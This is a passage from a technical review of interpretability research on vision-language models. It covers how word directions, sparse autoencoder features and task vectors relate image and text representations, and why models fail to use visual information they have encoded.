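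The country directions are therefore often enough to produce the right answer, but the model usually has other information it can use instead. That information could be a capital it has already computed, or content along directions the researchers did not choose. Within each of the three model families, larger models depended less on the country directions than smaller ones.

### From a text-only model into image patches

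In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow examine whether word directions from one model also work in another. They transferred word directions from language models to the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B. They use "J-space" to mean the whole arrangement of word directions, which is a looser sense than Gurnee and colleagues give it.

The two models use different coordinates, so Murphy and Brostow looked for a rotation R that lines up their word directions. If a_w and b_w are the directions for word w in the language model and in the encoder, each with the average direction subtracted, R makes the following sum as large as possible:

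Σ_w (R a_w) · b_w

R may turn directions, and it drops dimensions that have no counterpart in the other model, but it may not stretch or skew anything. The researchers fitted it on 1,446 words, which did not include the objects in the test. To turn a dog into an elephant, they computed

δ = R(a_elephant − a_dog)

and added it to the patch vectors in the last layer of the encoder, scaled to 8 per cent of the length of a typical patch vector. They then asked the model what it saw.

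In one version, the picture was two photographs of the old object side by side, and the researchers changed the patches in only one half. The model then reported the new object only in that half.

| Direction added to the patches | New object named, whole picture | New object named, changed half only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's own word directions | 99% | 100% |
| Rotated from language models | 87% | 92% |
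| Carried over by the best unrestricted linear map | 84% | – |
| Rotated from GloVe word vectors | 51% | – |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched words | – | 0% |
| None | – | 0.05% |

One of the four language models in these averages, Gemma 3, was also trained on images. The three text-only models did slightly better on whole pictures, at 91 per cent.

GloVe vectors come only from counts of which words occur near each other, so much of the effect requires no other information. They also have only 300 dimensions, but a rotation of the J-lens directions limited to 300 dimensions still reached 74 per cent. Using the language models' plain unembedding vectors instead of their J-lens directions lowered the result by only about six percentage points.

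The Jacobian matters more on the receiving side, since the encoder has no unembedding matrix. For 512 words, Murphy and Brostow compared the J-lens directions with averages of the encoder's internal vectors for pictures whose captions mention each word. The J-lens directions changed the reported object in 80 per cent of tests, and the averages did so in 41 per cent. Clutter in the pictures caused part of this difference, since averages from clean crops of single objects did better than those from whole scenes.

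The added direction might force the model to say a certain word, whatever it sees. To test this, Murphy and Brostow added the same direction, the difference between two objects, to other pictures. The model named the new object for 38 per cent of unrelated photographs and 26 per cent of grey images, compared with 87 per cent of pictures of the old object. When they asked about visual attributes without naming either object, the answers matched the new object for 74 per cent of questions, against 6 per cent without the change. The direction therefore partly forces the word, but most of its effect depends on what is in the picture.

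### Classifiers that have never seen text

Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, which could have given its encoder word-like directions. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers that had learned only to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered categories. They added the category names afterwards, to match the categories with words in the language models. They fitted each rotation on fewer than 600 names and tested it on 120 others.

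Adding a language model's rotated direction to the patches multiplied the odds of the intended category relative to the others by about 20. The effect was positive for all 437 classifier and language model pairs, and also when the researchers carried directions from the classifiers into the language models. Rotations fitted on mismatched names had almost no effect.

However, the rotated directions had only 23 per cent of the effect of a classifier's own directions, measured on the logarithmic scale of the classifiers' scores. They were also imprecise. Two-thirds of the increase also appeared in closely related categories, and the intended category ranked above all of these in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance.

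The agreement seems to depend on training a network to produce categories or words. DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, agreed with language models less than a baseline with random layers did, even after the researchers added a classifier on top. LatentLens still found related words for DINOv2's patches once Krojer and colleagues had trained a connector. Both results can hold because a connector can learn to turn a vector into words even if the encoder's own directions do not align with them.

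### What word directions miss

In the middle layers, the word directions span most of the space, so the full list of J-lens scores, one for each vocabulary item, would determine most of a vector's content. Two ostrich necks that curve differently would get slightly different scores for tens of thousands of words, but someone who looks only at the top ten would probably find "neck" both times. The details disappear mainly because a person can read only a few of the words.

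Averaging over contexts hides content whose effect on the output depends on the question. A direction that encodes an object's position might make "left" more likely after one question, "yes" after another and "no" after a third. Over many prompts these effects could largely cancel, so words for the position might never rank high, even though the position decides the answer each time.

A model can also use information that has an obvious name without that name appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue passages with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. Claude broke the lines in about the right place, but no number words appeared among the top J-lens readouts. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line,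 number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A multimodal model could similarly use an object's size or outline without any corresponding word in the readout.

Evidence from text models also conflicts on how much the rest of the vector matters. Gurnee and colleagues found that it had little effect on reports except through the J-space. In an experiment cited by Huang and Wang, Kawada and Kellis (2026) split vectors into a part rebuilt from word directions and a remainder, then swapped each part between runs in which a model accepted an answer supplied to it and runs in which it did not. Swapping the remainder lowered the acceptance rate, while swapping the word part left it unchanged.

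Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may have their special role because a language model can output only words. They predict that models that generate images could develop a visual counterpart. In a model such as Chameleon, whose vocabulary includes image codes, the J-lens formula would give each code its own direction, so researchers could look for such a counterpart. However, a single code would mean little to a human reader. Huang and Wang propose lenses that present a vector's content as images, video or sound, alongside or instead of words.

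## Shared and modality-specific features

The J-lens can find only content that some word direction captures. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of directions, called features, from the model's internal vectors. Some features may respond only to pictures, some only to text, and some to both.

### Splitting a vector into features

For an internal vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes a strength zⱼ for each feature, then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions dⱼ:

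zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · h + cⱼ)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

Training sets w, c, d and the constant b so as to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) used about 32,000 features, with around five active for a typical vector.

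An autoencoder might represent a patch of ostrich neck as three parts "bird" and one part "long and thin". It outputs only the numbers, so researchers name each feature by looking at the patches and words that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common.

Rajaram and colleagues recount that Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on text alone and found a feature in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge that was also active on images. This was an early sign that features can cross modalities.

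A simple score for how far a feature belongs to one modality compares its average strength on images and on texts:

score = average z on images / (average z on images + average z on texts)

A feature can be scored by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on texts. A feature that averages 0.6 on images and 0.2 on texts scores 0.75. Scores near 1 mean that the feature responds only to images, scores near 0 mean that it responds only to text, and scores in between mean that it responds to both. A feature that responds to both can still represent different things in each. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) describes a feature that responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text.

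### Text features applied to images

If a language model represents pictures the way it represents text, an autoencoder trained only on text should also reconstruct image vectors. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this by joining CLIP to the language model Gemma-2-2B with a linear connector. They kept both models frozen, so the existing text autoencoders for every layer of Gemma still fitted it.

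In the early layers, these autoencoders reconstructed image vectors poorly and needed many more features than they did for text. Both problems had largely disappeared by about layer 18 of 26. GPT-4o also checked whether the description of any of the three strongest features for each image matched something in it, and the match rate rose steeply towards the same layer.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image vectors are misaligned with language features before that point. Early image vectors may still have word-like content, because each layer's autoencoder covers only the text features of that layer. LatentLens, which compares across layers, matched image vectors at the input to text from the middle of the model. The autoencoder error was also measured in absolute terms, so image vectors would raise it simply by being longer than text vectors.

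Late alignment does not occur in every model either. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found it again in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, text autoencoders reconstructed image vectors poorly and the matching rate stayed low at every layer.

Kravets and colleagues then trained the connector to prevent the mismatch. They added the text autoencoders' error on image vectors to the usual loss:

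loss = caption loss + average over chosen layers of ‖SAE(h) − h‖²

With this term, image vectors fitted the text features from the first layer in all three language models. In Gemma-2-2B with the DINOv2 encoder, the matching rate roughly tripled. Benchmark scores mostly fell slightly in Gemma-2-2B and mostly rose in Llama. This fit results from training, as it does for patches trained for the logit lens, but it shows that the connector, as well as the language model, helps determine how text-like the image vectors are.

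The new fit also made the features usable for editing. In 100 photographs, the researchers added a text feature for a different object to the patches that covered the original one. A language model scored each edit 2 if the description changed cleanly, 1 if it also gained invented details and 0 if the edit failed. With DINOv2, edits averaged 1.46, compared with 0.06 for the same edits on a connector trained without the extra term.

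The edits worked much less well with CLIP, probably because its patches often carry information about other parts of the picture. For features that matched an object, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the patch with the strongest response lay inside the object's bounding box. In Gemma-2-2B, it was inside the box 93 per cent of the time with DINOv2 and 20 per cent with CLIP. A "cat" feature at a CLIP patch is therefore good evidence that the picture contains a cat, but not that the cat is at that patch.

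### Features learned from images and text together

An autoencoder trained only on text cannot have features for purely visual content, so Rajaram and colleagues trained theirs on a mixture of image and text positions, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Human raters described a feature's image examples and its text examples separately, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. The proportion of features with matching descriptions rose with depth.

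These later, shared features may matter little for describing pictures. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image positions to zero after layer 12, the model still wrote coherent descriptions, which suggests that most of the image information had already moved to the text positions. However, this is a weak test because a coherent description can still be wrong.

They also tried to make the model treat an image of one thing as another, for example hay bales as pizza, by adding a direction at every image position. Directions computed from pictures of the two classes worked, and an approximation built from only 20 autoencoder features did about as well. Directions computed from the class names did no better than random ones. Feucht and colleagues, and Murphy and Brostow, succeeded with word directions, but only after converting them with a matrix for use on image vectors. So in the layers where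 images can still be edited, the picture of a thing and its name seem to have different directions, at least in adapter-based models.

Liao and colleagues automated the raters' job for Qwen2.5-VL-7B by having language models summarise each feature's image examples and text examples, then compare the summaries. They did this for an ordinary autoencoder and for a "structured" one, which groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another and is trained in a way that discourages a feature from spreading over several groups.

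| Layer | Ordinary: active on both | Of these, same meaning | Structured: active on both | Of these, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 72% | 34% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 48% | 37% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 55% | 32% |

With the ordinary autoencoder, most features respond to both modalities, but more than two-thirds of these have a different meaning in each. Multiplying the two columns shows that only 20 to 25 per cent of interpretable features at each layer are active on both modalities and have the same meaning in both.

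The share of features active on both modalities depends heavily on the choice of autoencoder. At layer 15 of the same model, it is 68 per cent with one autoencoder and 40 per cent with the other, so such percentages describe the model and the autoencoder together. The choice of autoencoder may also explain why Liao and colleagues did not find the rise with depth that Rajaram and colleagues did. Liao and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder with 256 features per vector instead of about five, which gives each feature many more chances to respond to something unrelated in the other modality.

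*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence that is often cited alongside these studies. LLaVA-1.5 activated many of the same features for a picture of a clock as for the question "What is a clock?" But the researchers took the "image" features from the model's written answer about the picture, so both sets came from processing text. They call the result preliminary.

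### Regions instead of directions

A sparse autoencoder assumes that a feature has the same direction everywhere in the space. *Through the LENS* drops this assumption. Its method, LENS, divides the vectors at a layer into 8,192 regions, each with a centre μₖ and ten directions of its own, which form the columns of Wₖ:

h = μₖ + Wₖa + noise

where a holds the vector's ten coordinates within region k. The researchers sampled equal numbers of image and text positions from each captioned picture, so that patches would not dominate.

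In LLaVA-1.5, mixed regions, where neither modality dominates, are absent at layer 8 and become more common in deeper layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they are most common at layer 9. This early peak fits Qwen3-VL's design, which adds further image information in several early layers. The pattern was the same with other thresholds for calling a region mixed and with other numbers of regions.

Some mixed regions don't represent a single concept. The study's example from LLaVA contains pictures of rockets and text about space, but also the word "launches" in captions about a tennis player and a pop artist, so the automatic label, "space exploration", fits only some of its contents. An example from Qwen3-VL is more consistent, containing images of polar bears and text about them.

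The researchers also pulled vectors towards the centre of a region:

new h = (1 − α)h + αμₖ

They did this at the image positions of a plain grey picture and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched the region's label. At layer 8 of LLaVA, the median score was 1.31 for regions that belonged mainly to images and 1.24 for those that belonged mainly to text. So the model can use text-like vectors at image positions even at a layer with no mixed regions. This doesn't show that ordinary pictures produce such vectors, because α went up to 0.8, so the edit could replace most of the original.

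Regions can also correspond without overlapping. A further test involved matching 1,000 kinds of object across photographs, pictures of the written name, and the name as text. In several comparisons at middle layers, matching by the similarity between whole vectors was correct less than 1 per cent of the time, while matching by coordinates that recorded each vector's region and its position there was correct more than 27 per cent of the time.

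In LLaVA models and Gemma, shared features become common in roughly the second half of the language model. The Qwen models do not fit this pattern, and Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary connector never reached that stage on Kravets and colleagues' measures.

### One "sky" feature or two

The main dispute about method concerns CLIP-style encoders. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on such an encoder's image and text vectors often learns one feature for "sky" in pictures and another for "sky" in text. Researchers call this the modality split.

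The autoencoder may learn separate image and text features for the sky because the encoder itself has two directions for it. Alternatively, the encoder may have only one direction, which the autoencoder splits because image and text vectors have different averages, as the modality gap implies. Suppose a picture of the sky has the vector (3, 1) and the word "sky" has (−3, 1), where the first number represents the modality and the second represents the sky. If only one feature can be active at a time, the autoencoder needs separate features along (3, 1) and (−3, 1). If two can be active, it can learn one feature for "image", one for "text" and a single shared feature, (0, 1), for the sky.

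Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed how the autoencoder picks its features. Their version uses matching pursuit, which chooses the single feature that best fits the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the process on what is left:

rₜ = rₜ₋₁ − (dⱼ · rₜ₋₁)dⱼ, with r₀ = h

In the example, the first step removes (3, 0) from the picture and (−3, 0) from the word. This leaves (0, 1) in each case, so the second step chooses the same "sky" feature for both.

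On CLIP's vectors for captioned photographs, ordinary autoencoders produced features with modality scores mostly near 0 or 1. With matching pursuit, many scores lay in between, and three other encoders gave similar results. Both methods used the same vectors, so at least part of the split must come from the ordinary method. Costa and colleagues hypothesize that matching pursuit produces features with intermediate scores because it removes modality-specific content first. The modality score does not measure meaning, and Liao and colleagues found that features inside a language model that respond to both modalities often mean something different in each.

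Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) defend the first reading in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the feature in each autoencoder that best picked out that object. The cosine similarity between the two features' directions averaged 0.49, an angle of about 60 degrees. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same modality gave closer directions, so differences between training runs do not explain the whole gap.

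A difference in averages does not easily explain this result, because each autoencoder has its own constant b, which can absorb the average of its modality. The measurement is therefore better evidence for two directions than the paper's mathematical argument. Lee and colleagues prove that if the directions differ and the autoencoder has enough features, training it only to rebuild vectors will give each direction its own feature. But their model has no constant for each modality. The difference between the averages is then

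average image − average text = Σ (average zᵢ)(φᵢ − ψᵢ)

where φᵢ and ψᵢ are the image and text directions of concept i. If every pair of directions were identical, the averages would be too. In this model, any modality gap therefore implies different directions, so the model cannot tell the two readings apart.

The two papers are easier to reconcile if each direction has a shared part and a modality-specific part. Suppose the direction for the sky is (1, 1, 0) in pictures and (1, 0, 1) in text. The first number is shared, the second might represent a typical shade of blue, and the third might represent habits of phrasing. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.5, close to what Lee and colleagues measured, but a method that first removes the last two numbers would find a single feature. This also agrees with Dhimoïla and colleagues' finding that modality-specific content varies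 from item to item and is more than a constant offset.

Forcing the two directions into one feature has a cost. If their cosine similarity is ρ, the best single direction lies halfway between them and loses a fraction

(1 − ρ) / 2

of each one's squared length, or about a quarter when ρ is 0.49. In tests on artificial data, Lee and colleagues found that a training term like the one Dhimoïla and colleagues used aligned the features better as its weight increased, but recovered the true directions less well. Dhimoïla and colleagues had checked their term on data with identical features and on data with no shared features, but the difficult case lies in between.

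Lee and colleagues instead keep the two autoencoders separate and pair their features afterwards by how often they are active on the same captioned picture. This method ranked the right caption first for 16.0 per cent of photographs, using only the feature strengths, compared with 6.1 per cent for a single shared autoencoder. Both readings predict an improvement, because separate autoencoders also remove the difference between the modalities' averages. A more direct test would be to subtract each modality's average and then train a single autoencoder, because any split that remained could not come from the averages.

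Researchers have also begun to build the division between shared and modality-specific features into the autoencoders they use on language models. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) reserves some features for image positions and some for text positions, and lets both use the rest. The paper applies this method to the middle layers of two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL3-8B. The text features included one for hedges such as "seems to", and the shared features included one for zebras. The image features often marked background that the caption left out.

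They then scored a written answer by the proportion of its shared features that the picture also activated:

grounding = number of shared features active in both / number active in the answer

Training the models to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers reduced invented visual details more than training them on a language model's preferences did. The shared features therefore carry useful information about whether an answer fits the picture. They can't be used to measure how much the models naturally share between pictures and text, because the researchers fixed the number of features of each kind in advance and trained the shared ones to respond alike to a picture and its text.

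## How visual content is used in producing an answer

If a feature responds to both pictures and words, a model could use it for both. Whether it does depends on what happens between the image positions and the answer.

### From the image positions to the answer

Attention is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If a question follows the picture, the vectors at the image positions cannot depend on it at any layer. The 576 vectors for the ostrich photograph therefore have to hold whatever information a question might require, and the model has to select what is relevant at later positions.

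The image positions may need little further processing of their own. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's vectors already carry meaning that the language model can use directly. When the vectors carried less context from the rest of the picture, the language model largely compensated.

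The question positions then collect what they need. According to Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, they come to store global information about the picture. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the shallow layers attend mainly to text, while deeper layers attend to the few patches that contain the evidence. They often do so even when the answer is wrong. (In Chameleon, much of this traffic goes through the marker that closes the image.)

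The transfer of visual information from the image tokens is mostly complete by the last layers. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, removed all image tokens from the upper layers of eight models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, removing them from about the last five barely changed accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, which was 73.1 per cent compared with 72.3 when they were kept. Removing them from the last fifteen lowered it to 52.1. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell more, from 50.9 per cent to 47.5 with the smaller cut and to 26.1 with the larger one.

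### Matched tasks, different circuits

A model may use different parts of its network to reach the same answer from a picture and from text. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B with five tasks, each with a picture version and a text version: counting objects, doing sums, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling facts and judging the mood of a scene. In the counting task, the model got either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the same objects, followed by the same question.

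For each version, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can do most of the task. A component was an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position. Patching every component separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If a is a component's activation for one prompt and a′ is its activation for a prompt with a different answer, then

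importance ≈ |(a′ − a) × average of ∂D/∂a|

where D is the difference in score between the two answers. They ranked the components by importance and kept the smallest top group that preserved over 80 per cent of the model's performance. To measure this, they gave every component outside the group its activation from the other prompt:

faithfulness = (D with the circuit − D with everything replaced) / (D of the full model − D with everything replaced)

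If the full model favours the right answer by 5 units, replacing everything gives −3 and keeping only the circuit gives 3.5, then the circuit recovers 6.5 of the 8 units between −3 and 5. Its faithfulness is 6.5/8, or 0.81. On average, the text circuits contained 7 per cent of the components and the picture circuits 15 per cent.

The researchers then divided the number of components that two circuits share by the number of distinct components across both. Two circuits of ten components each, with four in common, have a raw overlap of 4/16, or 25 per cent. The researchers rescaled this overlap so that random circuits of the same sizes would score 0 per cent and identical circuits 100 per cent. Across the three models, the rescaled overlap averaged 18 per cent. It was close to zero at the positions of the picture or list, 12 per cent at the question and 38 per cent at the last position, where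 the answer forms.

The overlap at the question positions is surprisingly low, given that the words there are the same in both versions, but different components can do the same job. Swapping the question parts of the two circuits, or the answer parts, barely reduced faithfulness, while swapping the parts that process the picture or the list reduced it to the level of random components. These results deserve more weight than the exact overlap figures, because a method that chooses among redundant components might also give different sets for two batches of the same task.

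Image vectors became more similar to the vectors of the matching text in deeper layers, but mostly after later positions had already received the image information used for the answer. The researchers therefore ran each picture through the model twice. In the second run, they replaced the vectors at the image positions in an earlier layer with those from a later layer of the first run. This "back-patching" raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. On a standard set of picture questions, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

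These gains come from the best pair of layers for each model and task, which makes the method look better. Back-patching also gives the vectors extra processing, which might help by itself. To check this, the researchers back-patched the text versions too, and the gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of the settings. Repeating the procedure on pictures usually made results worse. The benefit also varied by task. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on judging mood, but no model gained more than 2.4 points on recalling facts.

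### A task shown in text and carried out on a picture

Text and pictures can also share a representation of the task the model is performing. Suppose a prompt lists "Greece : Athens" and four similar pairs, then gives a new country. The model isn't told to name the capital, so it has to work out the task from the examples. Earlier research on text models found that the vector at the colon after the new item summarises the task, and that researchers can copy this "task vector" into another prompt.

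In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) took task vectors from text examples and inserted them into prompts that contained only a picture and a colon. The six tasks included naming a country's capital, an animal's Latin name and a food's colour. The table gives the average accuracy.

| How the model learned the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
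|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the task | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Task vector from image examples | – | 20% | 31% |
| Task vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

Picking a random answer from the examples would score 14 per cent. With text examples in the prompt, the models often just described the picture or repeated part of the input. The single task vector worked much better, so the models had formed a usable summary of the task but did not apply it to the picture on their own. Text examples gave better task vectors than image examples, perhaps because with image examples the model first has to recognise what each image shows.

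The vectors also worked when they were taken from the language models on which LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 were built and inserted into the multimodal models, giving 37 and 52 per cent respectively. A way of handling words that a model learned from text alone can therefore work on pictures.

In Idefics2, the logit lens gave much the same sequence at the colon whether the examples used pictures or words. For capitals, it returned the colon itself in roughly the first half of the layers, then words such as "headquarters" and "cities", and the name of a city only in about the last tenth. At a middle layer, the task vectors grouped by task, while the vectors for the pictures and words in the examples still grouped by modality. The colon is a text position in every prompt, which makes it easier for picture and word examples to produce similar vectors there. The result concerns what the model should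 do with a picture. It does not show whether the model represents the picture's content in a form shared with text.

### Facts about pictured things

Back-patching helped least with recalling facts, and Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Too Late to Recall*. When a user asks in text which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in, the early MLPs at the positions of the name retrieve facts about it, and later layers pick out "Argentina". With a photograph, the model must first identify the glacier. If it does so only in the middle layers, the vector has already passed the early MLPs that hold the facts.

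Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models on questions about things shown in pictures and on the same questions in text. For adapter-based models, they gave the text version to the original language model. They first asked each multimodal model to name the thing in the picture and discarded the question if it could not, so the results exclude recognition failures. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures than with text. The table shows some of the results, with and without an instruction to reason in writing before answering.

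| Model | Text | Picture | Text, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Nikankin and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B recalled facts less accurately from pictures (66.5 per cent) than from text (80.7 per cent). They did not exclude pictures that the model failed to recognise, which may account for the difference.

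Gradient estimates and probes support the explanation. The gradient estimates showed that the text models relied on early layers at the name and on middle to late layers at the last position. For pictures, the LLaVA models used only the middle to late layers at the last position, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites. Probes could identify the pictured thing at every layer in Gemma and Qwen, but only from the middle to late layers in the LLaVA models.

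In the third test, the researchers took 100 questions that each LLaVA model got wrong and its original language model got right. They copied the early MLP outputs for the name from the language model into the LLaVA model, which corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16 per cent, and back-patching corrected 13 per cent. The comparison with random positions is not quite even, because for the 35 per cent result the researchers chose the position they estimated would push the model most towards the language model's answer.

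The probes read the average vector over the question positions, not the image positions. In the LLaVA models, the glacier's identity may have been present at the image positions before it reached the question positions. The probe results would be the same whether the models recognized the glacier late or transferred its identity late, and either delay would make the name arrive too late.

For adapter-based models, the comparison with the original language model has another weakness, because training on images may have erased some of the facts. But in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found a similar loss within multimodal models, whose recall of facts halved when they had to rely on a picture instead of a name. The gains from written reasoning also suggest that the models retain many of the facts. Once a model has written "Perito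 Moreno Glacier", its early layers can process the name as they would any other text.

### Content that the answer ignores

In other cases, the information is available throughout, but the model still answers as if it were not. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models with their own vision encoders on tasks that need little outside knowledge. In the matching tasks, the model must say which of four labelled points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another. To answer directly from the encoder, the researchers chose the labelled point whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point.

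They kept four encoders frozen and joined each to the language model Vicuna. With DINOv2, the results were:

| Task | Read directly from the encoder | Model's answer | Model's answer, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
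| Which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The models often did no better with the pictures than with a blank image, and tended to choose the same letters in both cases. But the direct method worked on vectors from the connector and from most layers of the language model, so those vectors still contained the information.

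Training a few extra prompt vectors for each task helped only slightly. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, each with 5,000 examples per task and the same number of trainable parameters. Fine-tuning the language model helped most, and in the matching tasks it increased the model's attention to the marked points and their labels.

The direct method had an easier task because the researchers gave it the points' locations. The language model had to find the dots, read their letters and then compare the patches. Some of the gap may therefore come from locating the points rather than comparing them. The depth test also used a module that the researchers had trained for it.

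*Encoded but Unused* (October 2026) estimates how many ordinary mistakes are failures to use what the model had encoded. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. One probe applies the logit lens to the object's patches at every layer and measures how highly the right word, such as "red", ranks against the other colours. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself. If both find evidence, the mistake counts as such a failure.

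By this measure, 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's mistakes and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's were failures of use. Since the probes can be wrong, the study also derives bounds. Let μ be the true share of mistakes in which the model had encoded the evidence. The probes find nothing in some of these, and in some of the remaining share, 1 − μ. Leaving out the first group gives

P(nothing found) ≥ (1 − μ) × P(nothing found, if the evidence is missing)

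The last probability is unknown, because nobody can observe directly whether the evidence is missing. The study replaces it with the rate at which the probes find nothing after the researchers add noise to the object, which gives

μ ≥ 1 − P(nothing found) / P(nothing found, with noise)

If the probes detect nothing in 15 per cent of mistakes, and nothing in 60 per cent after the noise is added, then μ is at least 75 per cent. The published lower bounds on μ are 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

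The bound assumes that the probes find nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as they do with noise. This assumption could fail if the probes respond to other clues. For example, they might predict "yellow" from patches that show only the outline of a banana, and noise could remove that clue too. The probes are also given the patches that belong to the object, whereas the model has to locate them, so "failure of use" includes failing to locate the right patches.

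The study tested this by increasing attention from all text positions to the object's patches. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the mistakes in which the probes had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, although most of the mistakes with supposedly usable evidence remained uncorrected.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss the effects of losing visual information. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed a large share of the image tokens and found that accuracy fell only slightly on a widely used test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image. But the model's internal support for an answer could weaken even when the answer stayed the same.

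### Replacing words with pictures

Another way to compare the two routes is to replace some words in a text question with pictures. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,516 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using 6,946 generated pictures. A question about drawing aces from a pack, for example, might contain pictures of the cards in place of the words. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy a "modality gap", which is unrelated to the distance between vectors.

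All 42 models did worse with the pictures. The drop ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B and averaged 19.6. It averaged 10.1 points for models trained to reason and 25.5 for the others. Among open models with known training compute, the drop was only 2.8 points smaller for each tenfold increase in compute.

Most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from recognising what a picture stands for, because the loss was much smaller when the pictures showed the replaced words in writing than when they showed the things themselves. Adding blank white pictures to the original questions changed accuracy by at most one point, so longer inputs do not explain the loss.

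Some pictures were probably ambiguous. Two people who had to choose the intended concept from a few options were right for 92.0 and 89.2 per cent of the pictures. Questions contained 4.58 pictures on average, so if errors were independent, these people would identify every picture in only 59 to 68 per cent of questions. However, the surrounding text often helps to identify a picture, and the researchers had kept only questions that a model could answer from captions of the pictures.

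Asking three models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on both versions but did not reliably reduce the loss. This seems to conflict with the gains that Venhoff and colleagues found, but they counted only pictures that the model had recognised. Written reasoning can help a model retrieve facts by putting the name of a recognised thing into the text, but not if the model writes the wrong name.

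### When a long answer stops needing the image

During a long written answer, the model can keep returning to the image or rely on what it has already written. Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text rises. To test whether the image still mattered, they deleted all image tokens from the model's memory after a set number of generated tokens. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was as follows:

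| Image removed after | Mathematics (WeMath) | Logic (LogicVista) | General (MMStar) | Illusions (HallusionBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3% | 50.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| 50 tokens | 64.6% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 73.9% |
| 100 tokens | 69.9% | 42.9% | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| 200 tokens | 71.7% | 49.1% | 68.0% | 73.9% |

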